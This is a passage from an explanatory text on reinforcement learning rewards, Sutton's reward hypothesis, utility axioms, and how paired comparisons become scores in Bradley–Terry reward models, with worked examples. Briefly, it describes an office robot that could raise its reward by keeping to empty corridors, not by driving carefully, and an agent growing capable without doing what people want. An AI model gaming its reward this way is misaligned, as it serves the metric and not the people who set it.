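$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose the can-collecting robot is still learning, and its estimate for recharging on a low battery is 2. It recharges and receives a reward of 0. The battery is now high, and its highest estimate for any action in that state is 5.

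1. The experience suggests a value of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.
2. This is 2.5 more than the old estimate of 2.
3. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate rises by 1.25, to 3.25.

The estimated value of recharging has risen, although recharging earned nothing, because it led to a better state. If the 5 stayed the same, repeating the step would raise the estimate to 3.875 and then closer to 4.5. But the 5 is also an estimate, and other updates will move it towards 13.8, the value that policy iteration found for a high battery. The robot's estimate can reach that value without a model of how often a search drains the battery.

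Watkins called this approach incremental dynamic programming in his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). Barto was its external examiner. The thesis only sketched a proof that Q-learning arrives at the right values, and Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not show that this happens with probability 1. In 1992 he and Watkins published a corrected proof, which assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

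Reinforcement learning can take a very long time. Watkins gives the example of a grid of 500 by 500 cells, in which high values spread back slowly from the target and the agent gets stuck in what he calls "path habits". He considers reinforcement learning only half of an algorithm, with the control of exploration as the other half.

Paul Werbos had been arguing since 1977 for combining trial-and-error learning with dynamic programming, but other researchers widely adopted Watkins's treatment, which used the Markov decision process (MDP) as the common framework.

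### A reward that cannot be wrong

Researchers also adopted the convention that the reward in an MDP comes from the environment. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's own motors and whatever computes its reward, even if that computation happens inside the robot. They place the reward outside the agent because the reward defines the task. A robot meant to collect cans would have no reason to look for them if it could set its own reward.

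Q-learning treats the reward as correct by definition. An agent may know exactly how its environment computes the reward, but it has no way to question it. When experience suggested 4.5 and the robot's estimate was 2, the update changed the estimate, even though the reward of 0 might have been a mistake. Random errors do limited harm, because an MDP allows rewards to vary by chance and repeated updates average them out. But if the reward for one action is always a point too high, the agent will learn to value that action too highly, and the 1992 proof guarantees that its estimates will converge to values that include the error.

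The founders of the field knew that a designer could choose the wrong reward. One exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. The robot doesn't improve, because an escape after 10,000 steps earns as much as one after 20. A reward of −1 for every step in the maze would favour faster escapes. Barto compares the problem to the myth of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. But he treats it as a problem for the designer, who has to set the reward function before learning starts.

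Rewards for pole-balancing are easy to choose. The designer can give +1 for every step the pole stays up, or give −1 when it falls and discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fall on the tenth step reduces the return from the start by 0.39, and a fall on the fiftieth reduces it by less than 0.01. Either way, balancing for longer gives a higher return, and balancing for longer is all anyone wants from the program.

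Backgammon is just as clear-cut, because the rules determine who has won. It also satisfies two of the three assumptions behind Bellman's equation: the probabilities are known, and the current position is all that matters for the rest of the game. But there are about 10²⁰ positions, and Barto estimated that the fastest computers of the early 1990s would have needed over 1,000 years to go through them once.

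Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon (1992) got round this by learning only from positions that came up in games against itself. A neural network estimated the chance of winning from each position, and temporal-difference learning adjusted the network after every move. The reward was zero except for a win. The first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves because the network started with random weights. After about 300,000 games, the program played roughly as well as Tesauro's earlier Neurogammon, which had learned from experts' moves and won the 1989 World Backgammon Olympiad. Tesauro then added features based on expert knowledge, and after 1.5 million games a later version played about as well as the world's best players. Some of them changed their opening moves to match the program's.

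The added features brought human judgement into TD-Gammon's description of the board but did not change the reward. If an expert's idea of a strong position was wrong, training on the results of games could correct it.

Even when a game has a clear winner, a reward for winning may not include everything the designers care about. Tesauro and his colleagues later used the same learning method to decide how much IBM's Watson should bet in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They found that the bets with the highest estimated chance of winning carried "a frightening amount of risk", so they made Watson bet more cautiously, although this slightly lowered its expected chance of winning.

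When a person supplies the reward, there may be no fixed rule that determines it. One example is Sutton and Barto's robot, which loses reward when somebody yells at it. To treat this as an MDP, the designer has to assume that yelling depends only on the state and the robot's action. In an office, it also depends on how someone slept and how often the robot has already bumped into them that morning, and the robot's state is unlikely to include either. People may get used to the robot and stop yelling even though it still bumps into them just as hard. The robot can also improve its reward equally by driving more carefully or by keeping to corridors where nobody is around to yell. If somebody yells at it for a collision they caused, the update still lowers the value of the robot's action.

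## Can every goal be expressed as one number?

A designer who wants an office robot to stop annoying people has to turn that wish into rewards. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that something like this is always possible. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is "well thought of as maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single number that the agent receives, called the reward. The expected value is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022).

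The claim that every goal can be expressed as one number can mean two things. It can mean that every goal has a corresponding reward, so that maximising the reward amounts to pursuing the goal. It can also mean that designers can write this reward down, which is a much stronger claim. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the two with a story about a designer, Alice, who decides what she wants a learning agent, Bob, to do and then needs a reward that will get him to do it. Such a reward might not exist, or Alice might be unable to find it even if it does. The paper cites earlier researchers who noticed how hard it is to put a dollar value on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Sutton's wording is closer to the claim that the reward exists, and most of the theorems concern that claim.

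### A single scale of good

The *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, advised readers making a decision to consider how good or bad each result would be and how probable it was. Lambert and colleagues begin their history of measured preferences with this book.

The obvious way to value a gamble for money is to multiply each prize by its probability and add up the results. In the eighteenth century, Nicholas Bernoulli described a game where this method gives an absurd answer. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 ducats if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible ending adds 1 ducat to the average winnings, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play.

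His cousin Daniel Bernoulli, who published his solution in 1738, and Gabriel Cramer independently suggested that people judge money by its usefulness, or utility, rather than its amount. Suppose that 2 ducats have a utility of 1 and that each doubling adds 1 more. The average utility of the game is then 2, the same as the utility of receiving 4 ducats for certain.

Jeremy Bentham applied the idea of a common scale to pleasures and pains of every kind, but he had no reliable way to measure them. In a 1926 essay, Frank Ramsey gave the first axiomatic treatment of expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli had done calculations with these ideas almost two centuries earlier, although Lambert and colleagues call Ramsey's essay the first quantitative application of them.

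### Four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when a person's preferences fit on a utility scale. They considered preferences among gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Four conditions, or axioms, are necessary and sufficient:

- Completeness. Given any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Being equally happy with an apple or a banana is fine. Someone who cannot rank justice against mercy, and does not find them equally good either, breaks the axiom.
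- Transitivity. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate. (Experimenters have found people whose choices go round in a circle.)
- Continuity. For the same person, there is some gamble between an apple and chocolate that is exactly as good as a banana for certain.
- Independence. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.

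The continuity axiom makes it possible to measure utility. Chocolate can be assigned a utility of 0 and an apple a utility of 1. If the person finds a banana exactly as good as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, the banana's utility is 0.7. The other axioms ensure that these numbers can be averaged. An even chance of an apple or a banana therefore has a utility of 0.85, so the person prefers it to a guaranteed banana.

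The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With chocolate at 20 and the apple at 30, the banana would be at 27, and every ranking would stay the same. Preferences among gambles therefore fix the scale except for its zero and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Calling the apple twice as good as something else is meaningless, but differences can be compared. On both scales, the step from banana to apple is three sevenths of the step from chocolate to banana. The theorem doesn't give two people the same zero or unit, which matters when developers pool preferences from different people.

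Bentham thought of the amount of good as the reason for a choice, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started with the choices and used numbers only to summarise them.

### An axiom about time

A utility for final outcomes still has to be converted into a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as preferences among histories and gambles on histories, where a history is a record of everything the agent observes and does. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility. The designer can then reward the agent after each step by the change in the history's utility, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. In this sense, the reward hypothesis follows from the four axioms alone.

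But a reward of this kind may depend on everything that has happened since the start. The algorithms that grew out of Bellman's work use a simpler one, a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To guarantee that a Markov reward exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference". Imagine two possible futures, A and B, and a step $t$ that could come before either. The difference in value between "$t$, then A" and "$t$, then B" must be a fixed multiple, between 0 and 1, of the difference between A and B. The multiple may depend on the step but not on the futures. The utility $u$ of a history $h$ with the step $t$ placed before it is then

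$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is the multiple, which serves as its discount factor. If A is worth 10, B is worth 4, the step earns 1 and its discount factor is 0.9, the two longer histories are worth 10 and 4.6. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 5.4, but the order is the same.

A goal violates this axiom if taking one step reverses which option is better next. Someone who wants dinner to differ from lunch prefers soup after a salad lunch and salad after a soup lunch. No fixed multiple between 0 and 1 produces both preferences.

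The main theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount factor for each step, ranks histories the same way. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves this ranking unchanged, but adding 1 to every reward could change it by favouring longer histories. Using the same discount factor for every step, as is usual, further narrows the range of goals that a reward can express.

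The paper also gives a procedure that designers could use to construct the reward from preferences. For a thermostat with 50 temperature readings and two actions, they would have to rank about 200 very short histories and find a break-even gamble for each, which is tedious but feasible. The same work would be infeasible for a system that writes text. The procedure also works only if the designer's answers already satisfy the axioms.

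### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues had already shown that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. They considered three ways to define a task: listing acceptable policies, ranking policies, and ranking sequences of states and actions. For each, they found a task and an environment for which no Markov reward works.

One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. Imagine a robot that patrols two rooms in turn and shows a red or a blue light in each. Alice wants different colours in the two rooms and doesn't mind which goes where. The robot's state is simply the room it is in. Alice might try a reward of 1 for red in room 1 and 1 for blue in room 2:

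| Light in room 1 | Light in room 2 | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | 2 |
| Blue | Red | Yes | 0 |
| Red | Red | No | 1 |
| Blue | Blue | No | 1 |

The second policy is acceptable but earns less than the two unacceptable ones. Together, the two acceptable policies show each colour once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same combined reward. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it reduces both of room 2's rewards by the same factor.

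This is the lunch and dinner problem again, and memory solves it. If the robot's state includes the last colour it showed, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever the new colour is different. A single number was enough once the robot's state was sufficiently detailed. But adding memory can require much more computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

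To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike. Because the tasks were generated at random, these results are little evidence about the tasks that designers actually set.

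*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem as if every finite environment contained a task that reward cannot express. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, Alice can reward the actions she accepts.

The 2021 paper also provides algorithms that take a complete description of the environment and the task, and efficiently find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. But two environments may each have a suitable reward even though no single reward works in both, so Alice has to know which environment Bob will operate in.

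In another experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid with a fire in one cell, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. The two policies on Alice's list were extremely cautious near the fire. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent learned a policy close to these but not identical to either. With the reward designed by the algorithm, the agent learned one of Alice's policies.

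### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes another hypothesis, which is easily confused with Sutton's, partly because he co-wrote the paper. The hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel that maximises its food, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves, so these abilities don't need separate rewards. Sutton's earlier hypothesis is about whether rewards can represent goals, while this one is about the abilities an agent develops by pursuing any such reward.

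The best evidence in "Reward is enough" came from AlphaZero, a program that received a reward only at the end of each game of Go and mastered openings, tactics and endgames, which researchers had once treated as separate problems. The paper did not guarantee how much experience such learning would take in richer environments. Language models have since become fluent by predicting text, before any training by reward, so reward is at least not the only way to acquire such abilities.

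Silver and colleagues argued that the choice of reward might matter little for intelligence. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects could end up studying tides, inventing tools, persuading people to help and founding a pebble-collecting corporation. If they are right, the choice matters even more to people who want to use the agent, because it could become very capable without doing what they want, such as cleaning a kitchen. For goals that are hard to define, they suggested that people could supply the reward themselves, for example with a thumbs-up. A person then doesn't have to write a rule, but their judgements have to be consistent enough for some rule to fit them.

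Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. With the word "aligned", they shift the dispute from what a system can do back to whether it pursues the right goals. Critics of expressing goals as a single number have mostly pointed to conflicting aims, limits and risk.

### Several aims

A self-driving taxi should be safe, punctual and economical. Silver and colleagues argue that one reward can combine such aims by weighting them. But someone has to choose the weights, and some people doubt that suitable weights exist. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has argued that some values have no common measure. They ask what unit anyone could use to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. A reward must satisfy the completeness axiom, so a designer who writes one down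 can't leave the two unranked. Abel and colleagues still consider the reward hypothesis useful for organising research, but they recommend that designers know what they are giving up and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

Others accept that all outcomes can be ranked but deny that every loss can be offset by a large enough gain. A strict priority for safety, under which no amount of time saved justifies any extra risk of death, violates the continuity axiom because no level of risk makes the gamble break even. Melvin Hausner dropped that axiom in 1953 and obtained a list of utilities in order of priority instead of a single utility. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a similar framework for MDPs. The mathematics is sound, but few passengers could live by such a rule, because it would forbid taking a taxi to save ten minutes if the ride added any risk of death.

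Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward cannot. Miura proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards can pick it out. In the patrol example, Alice could count red and blue lights separately and require at least one of each per round. This needs no memory, but it sets minimums instead of maximising a total. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that an animal's many drives, such as hunger and thirst, are no obstacle to a single reward, since a fixed function can combine them. The difficulty arises when a drive works as a minimum requirement.

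### Limits and risk

Bowling and colleagues reply that goals with limits can break the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest trips it can get while using at most 10 units of energy on average. The motorway uses 12 units and a slower road uses 8, so the company chooses the slower road. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi makes this trip or a short one that uses 4 units. The motorway plan now averages 8 units and the slower-road plan 6. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers the motorway, although the only change was to mix both options with the same short trip.

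If the coin flip then results in the long trip, the taxi takes the motorway because of a short trip that never happened. Bowling and colleagues find this hard to defend, and for a single trip their objection is reasonable. A company that must stay within a yearly energy budget can avoid the problem by ranking whole years by the energy the taxis actually used. Calculating the reward then requires a record of past trips.

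Ordinary caution about money fits the axioms, as Bernoulli's utilities show, but the goal of keeping the total reward predictable does not. In an example based on one by Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is exactly 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average will prefer the second policy, which requires remembering the first reward. No Markov reward makes this policy the only optimal one unless the state includes that first reward.

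Adding the number to the state fixes the example, and the designer can then reward the opposite choice. But the designer had to work out the best behaviour first. Trial and error is meant to discover that behaviour, so a reward that merely describes it leaves the agent little to learn.

Researchers are still developing formal alternatives to a single Markov reward. Abel and Ho list constraints, priorities, average reward and logical formulas among the ways to specify goals that a Markov reward cannot express. They point out that Markov rewards owe much of their popularity to how easily dynamic programming handles them. This is a good practical reason to use them, but it is not evidence that people's goals have this form.

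### Do people's judgements satisfy the axioms?

These theorems do not show that real people's judgements satisfy the axioms. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais proposed a test of independence that many people fail. Most would rather have a million for certain than an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 10% chance of five million than an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million as well.

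Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour may not reflect their goals, since someone can have a perfectly consistent goal and pursue it badly. This is a fair defence of the theorem, which only describes goals that satisfy the axioms. It is less help to developers who learn a reward from people's choices, because they have no separate record of the goal to check the choices against. If the comparisons form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can fit them all. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) adds that pooled preferences may fit no single reward even when the model can tell every answer apart.

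Incomplete preferences are harder to notice than circular ones, because a labeller who has to pick one of two answers will record a preference even when they have none.

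## How does a choice between two things become a score?

People who have to choose repeatedly between two equally good things pick each about half the time. If one is slightly better, they pick it a little more often, and if it is much better, they pick it almost every time. Psychologists learned to use this inconsistency to measure how far apart two things are. They started with physical sensations, such as how heavy a weight feels, and moved on to opinions in the 1920s.

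The physiologist Ernst Weber had found that the smallest difference in weight a person can notice is roughly a fixed fraction of the weight. In 1860 Gustav Fechner used this finding to construct a scale of sensation, treating every just noticeable difference as an equal step. Suppose someone can barely tell 100 grams from 102, and 200 grams from 204. It then takes 35 steps to get from 100 grams to 200, and another 35 to get from 200 to 400. Sensation $S$ grows with the logarithm of the weight:

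$$S = k \ln\frac{I}{I_0}$$

Here $I$ is the physical intensity, $I_0$ is the faintest intensity the person can notice, and $k$ sets the size of the unit.

The threshold is not sharp, because the same person gives different answers about the same two weights on different occasions. Experimenters therefore had to pick a rate of correct answers, such as 75%, and call a difference noticeable if people reached that rate. Fechner's scale also depends on a physical measurement, such as weight in grams, and no such measurement exists for the quality of handwriting.

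### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Louis Thurstone taught these methods at the University of Chicago and agreed with William James that they were "the dullest part of psychology". He recalls in *The Measurement of Value* that he began to ask students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious, instead of which of two weights was heavier. He then looked for a theory that fitted the whole table of answers, so that it could restore a few percentages if somebody erased them. After many months he found an equation that worked.

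Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), assumes that a handwriting specimen makes a slightly different impression each time a person looks at it. He defines the scale so that these impressions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the specimen's score is the centre of its curve. In a comparison, the person chooses whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The more the two curves overlap, the more often the worse specimen wins. The probability that A beats B is

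$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_A - S_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

The scores are $S_A$ and $S_B$, and the spreads of the impressions are $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$. The function $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations into a proportion, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. The correlation $r$ measures how much the two impressions vary together. It is positive if a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and negative if an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.

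Because the full equation is laborious to apply, Thurstone described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, $r$ is zero and every item has the same spread. If that spread is the unit, a win rate of 84% puts A 1.41 units above B. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", since some items are more ambiguous than others. His paper *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which B beats A and C beats B, each in 71% of comparisons. One of the two distances is 1.5 times the other because the spreads differ, but Case V would make them equal.

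Thurstone also extended the law to groups in which each person judges each pair only once. Disagreement between people then takes the place of one person's changes of mind. He considered this safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices". A split can make the percentages misleading, because if half the judges choose A and half choose B, it could mean that everyone finds them equally good or that each half strongly prefers a different one. He later gave artichokes and oysters as examples of things for which a single bell curve is unlikely to fit a group's judgements.

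### From weights to opinions

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone describes giving 266 students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. The students had to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even if they were only guessing. All four sex offences ranked as more serious than every property offence. From the scores and spreads, Thurstone calculated that 83% of the students would consider seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Some other calculations were off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

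Thurstone had derived the scores from these same answers, so the close fit shows that a few dozen numbers can summarise 171 percentages fairly well, but not that they can predict new choices. The scores also put one pair in the wrong order. Of the students who compared homicide directly with rape, 56% judged homicide worse, yet rape got the higher score because of how students judged it against the other offences. Thurstone thought this might be due to unreliable data.

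In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), Thurstone applied the idea to statements about pacifism, prohibition and the church. He wanted to know which statements people considered more militaristic, whether or not they agreed with them. If 90% of readers consider statement A more militaristic than B, but only 60% consider it more militaristic than C, then A is closer to C than to B. Once the statements are on the scale, another person's attitude can be measured as the average position of the statements they agree with.

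Thurstone conceded that no single number can fully describe an attitude, but pointed out that the same is true of a table, and people still measure its height or its price. A scale for one attitude therefore has to exclude statements about something else. The opinion that prohibition has increased smoking, for example, doesn't belong on a scale of how far the law should restrict drinking. *L.L. Thurstone and Controversy* quotes his recollection of "a storm of criticism" from people who assumed that attitudes were by definition unmeasurable.

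As a test of his method, Thurstone also required that the scale not depend on the opinions of the people who construct it, so militarists and pacifists should place the statements in about the same positions. Until there was evidence, he assumed that they would. The test makes sense for a question like "which is more militaristic?", but not when the judges say which item they prefer. *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* describes an experiment in which several hundred students chose between pairs drawn from twenty nationalities. Their choices ranked Americans first, followed by people from other English-speaking countries. That scale describes the students, and a different group would have produced a different one.

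### From chess to economics

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo, better known for his work on set theory, reached a simpler formula in 1929. He wanted to rank chess players fairly even when some of them had not played each other. He gave each player a positive strength $u$, so that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{u_A}{u_A + u_B}$$

A player with a strength of 3 beats a player with a strength of 1 in three games out of four. Zermelo chose the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With these strengths, the formula predicts the same total number of wins for each player as the player actually had.

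Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. If each item's score $s$ is the logarithm of its strength, the formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use for reward models, the probability that a person chooses one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The model is Thurstone's Case V with a slightly different bell curve.

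In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a more general formula from an assumption about choice. According to his choice axiom, the odds of choosing A rather than B stay the same whatever else is on offer. If a diner is twice as likely to choose soup as salad, adding fish to the menu may make both less likely, but soup stays twice as likely as salad. It follows that every option has a strength, and that the probability of choosing it is its share of the total:

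$$P(A \text{ from a set } T) = \frac{u_A}{\sum_{j \in T} u_j}$$

With two options, this is Zermelo's formula again.

The economist Daniel McFadden reinterpreted the formula in the 1970s. He assumed that people always choose the option with the highest utility, but that a researcher can observe only part of it. The utility of option $i$ is $U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $V_i$ is the part the researcher can model and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else, such as a commuter's dislike of a particular bus driver. If the $\varepsilon$ terms are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choices follow Luce's formula with $u_i = e^{V_i}$. The randomness can then lie entirely in what the researcher doesn't know, rather than in people's fluctuating impressions, as in Thurstone's account. Researchers can't tell which account is right from the choice percentages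 alone.

Elo ratings in chess, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, now usually use the same formula on a different scale. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the higher-rated player. Organisations also use the formula to rank chatbots from users' choices between pairs of answers.

### A worked example

Suppose judges compare three essays, A, B and C, and A beats B in 75 of 100 trials.

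1. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, so the gap between A and B is ln 3, about 1.10.
2. B beats C in 60 of 100 trials. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41.
3. The gap between A and C is the sum of these, about 1.50, which corresponds to odds of 4.5 to 1.
4. The model therefore predicts that A beats C in 4.5 out of 5.5 trials, or about 82 of 100.

Thurstone's Case V also predicts 82. On an Elo scale the gaps are 191 and 70 points, which add up to 261. Nobody has to compare A with C to get this prediction, which is useful when there are thousands of items and judges can compare only a small fraction of the pairs.

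Now suppose judges do compare A with C, and A wins only 50 of 100 comparisons. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the result is about four standard errors from the prediction, even after allowing for sampling error in all three counts. Giving the essays different spreads doesn't explain the result either, because in Thurstone's general equation, if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must beat C more than half the time.

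The Bradley–Terry model can still produce scores from all three results, but none of the predictions fit:

| Comparison | Observed wins in 100 | Prediction after fitting all three |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75 | 63 |
| B over C | 60 | 48 |
| A over C | 50 | 62 |

C's fitted score is slightly higher than B's, although B won 60 of their 100 comparisons. C won more comparisons overall, 90 to B's 85, because it did better against A.

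The judges may have paid attention to different things in different pairs, such as style when comparing A with B and accuracy when comparing A with C. Or they may disagree with each other. Imagine 100 people, each of whom always follows their own fixed ranking. Fifty rank the essays A, B, C; 25 rank them C, A, B; 15 rank them C, B, A; and 10 rank them B, C, A. Then 75 people prefer A to B, 60 prefer B to C, and 50 prefer A to C. No set of three scores can reproduce these combined choices, even though each person is consistent.

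### What the score measures

Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between them the same, so the zero is arbitrary. Thurstone gave a score of zero to vagrancy, the offence the students considered least serious, but that doesn't mean they thought it harmless. Likewise, a positive score means only that something did better than whatever scored zero, not that it is good.

The unit of the score depends on how inconsistent the judgements are. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 between two scores means that the higher-scoring item wins about 73% of the time. If one judge prefers A to B in 75 of 100 trials, the gap is 1.10. If another prefers A in 99 of 100, the gap is 4.60. The second judge may care more about the difference, or may be more attentive. If A wins every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

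Developers record each judgement only as "chosen" or "rejected", but a large collection of these records can still show strength of preference, because it shows how reliably one kind of answer beats another. The model converts this reliability into the difference between their scores.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility instead measures the gaps between options by the risks a person would accept. Almost everyone offered a choice between $10 and $11 takes the $11, so a scale based on how often people choose each option puts the two very far apart. But suppose someone finds $10 for certain exactly as good as a 91% chance of $11 and a 9% chance of nothing. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $11 has a utility of 1, then $10 has a utility of 0.91, and the extra dollar adds only 0.09.

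According to Lambert, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in theory justifies modelling preferences as numbers and maximising their expected value. But the theorem concerns choices between gambles, and a labeller usually compares two finished answers. Maximising the average of Bradley–Terry scores treats the gaps between scores as though they came from choices between gambles. This would be justified if people's hesitation between two answers fell in proportion to the risk they would take to get the better one, but the comparisons provide no evidence that it does.

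Thurstone hoped to connect his work with the idea of utility. He discussed utility with the economist Henry Schultz around 1930 and concluded that they were working on different aspects of the same problem. His laboratory later reported an experiment that determined a zero point for a utility scale and showed that subjective values can be added together, which is more than ordinary paired comparisons can establish.

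### Choices that go in a circle

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky set out to find choices that no scale could represent. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Each gamble was on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose by prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but to choose by probability when comparing gambles far apart.

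Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices tended to follow this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and judged each pair 20 times in total, mixed with other gambles so that they wouldn't remember their earlier choices. Each student knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money. When Tversky counted each student's majority choice for each pair, six of the eight had preferences that went in a circle, and by his statistical test the result was significant for five.

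For the first student, the Bradley–Terry model gives the following predictions when fitted to all ten pairs:

| Comparison | Observed | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 75% | 48% |
| b over c | 85% | 56% |
| c over d | 80% | 48% |
| d over e | 85% | 49% |
| a over e | 15% | 51% |

Each gamble won about half of its comparisons overall, so all five get nearly the same score. These scores imply that the student was almost indifferent between the gambles, although the student chose quite reliably in every pair in the table. If the model were fitted only to the four comparisons between neighbours, it would predict that a beats e more than 99% of the time.

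Another student told Tversky, quite accurately, that the method was to take the higher prize when the gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. Asked whether this could lead to circular choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." In a second experiment, Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and had them choose between college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. About 31% of the triples were circular, compared with the 20% he would have expected from transitive preferences with some random variation.

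Tversky chose participants and gambles that would produce circular choices, where someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, so his results don't show how common such choices are. He thought people would be more likely to compare options feature by feature when they see the features side by side, and to evaluate each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time. Only evaluating each option as a whole guarantees that a single score can represent the choices.

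Whether anyone's preferences are really circular is still in dispute. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give the example of a professor who always chooses the nearest of three meeting places. She teaches in a different building each day, so over time she prefers the first place to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each two thirds of the time. On any given day her preferences are perfectly transitive. Changing preferences of this kind must still obey a limit:

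$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$$

The three essays satisfy it, since 0.75 + 0.60 − 0.50 is 0.85. For Tversky's first student, gambles a, c and e give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15, or 1.15, which is over the limit. With 20 trials per pair, though, an excess of this size in one triple could be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues examined 107 pooled data sets from other studies. Only 12 went over the limit, and only 4 of those did so by a statistically significant amount, which is about as many as chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues place little weight on this result because in some of the studies a person's answers may have influenced each other.

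They also report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's statistics in 1985 and found only one significant violation, while Myung and colleagues used a different method in 2005 and supported Tversky. Later experiments have not settled the matter. According to *Risky decision making*, several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individuals whose majority choices went in a circle.

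The outcome of this dispute matters less for the Bradley–Terry model than it may seem. Regenwetter and colleagues defend people's rationality by letting their rankings change from one occasion to another. The professor is rational, but the model would give her three meeting places identical scores and predict a 50% split for every pair.

### Debreu's records

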